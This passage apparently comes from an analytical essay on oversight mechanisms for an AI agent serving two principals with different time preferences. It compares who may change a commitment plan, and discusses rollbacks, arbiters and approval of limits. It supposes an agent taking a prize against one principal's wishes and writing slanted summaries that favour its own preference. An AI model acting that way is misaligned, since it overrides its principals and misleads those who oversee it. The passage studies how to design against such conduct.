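| Who can change the plan | If nothing has changed | If the factor was wrong and both want the prize now |
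| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | Takes the prize, against the patient principal's wishes | Takes the prize |
| Nobody | Waits | Waits, against both principals' wishes |
| Both principals together | Waits | Takes the prize |

This arrangement also removes most of the agent's reason to restrict itself, because principals who started from an efficient plan will not both agree to replace it unless something unforeseen happens. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools of roughly this kind outside the agent, including software-based commitment devices and "rollbacks", which void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback could cancel a transfer, but it can't return a prize that the principals have already enjoyed, so if a stock runs down with use, the check has to come before the agent draws on it.

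Requiring both principals to agree can make mistakes hard to correct. If the record wrongly gives the patient principal 70% of the weight at date 0, that principal gains from the error and can refuse to correct it. Corrections therefore need a separate route, such as an arbiter who can compare the record with the original agreement. The principals also depend on the agent for much of what they know. A naive agent at date 2 prefers to take the prize, so a summary it writes for them may favour the change. If the agent acts many times a minute, the principals can't approve every step, but they could approve the weights and the limits on what the agent may do, and leave the individual draws to the agent.
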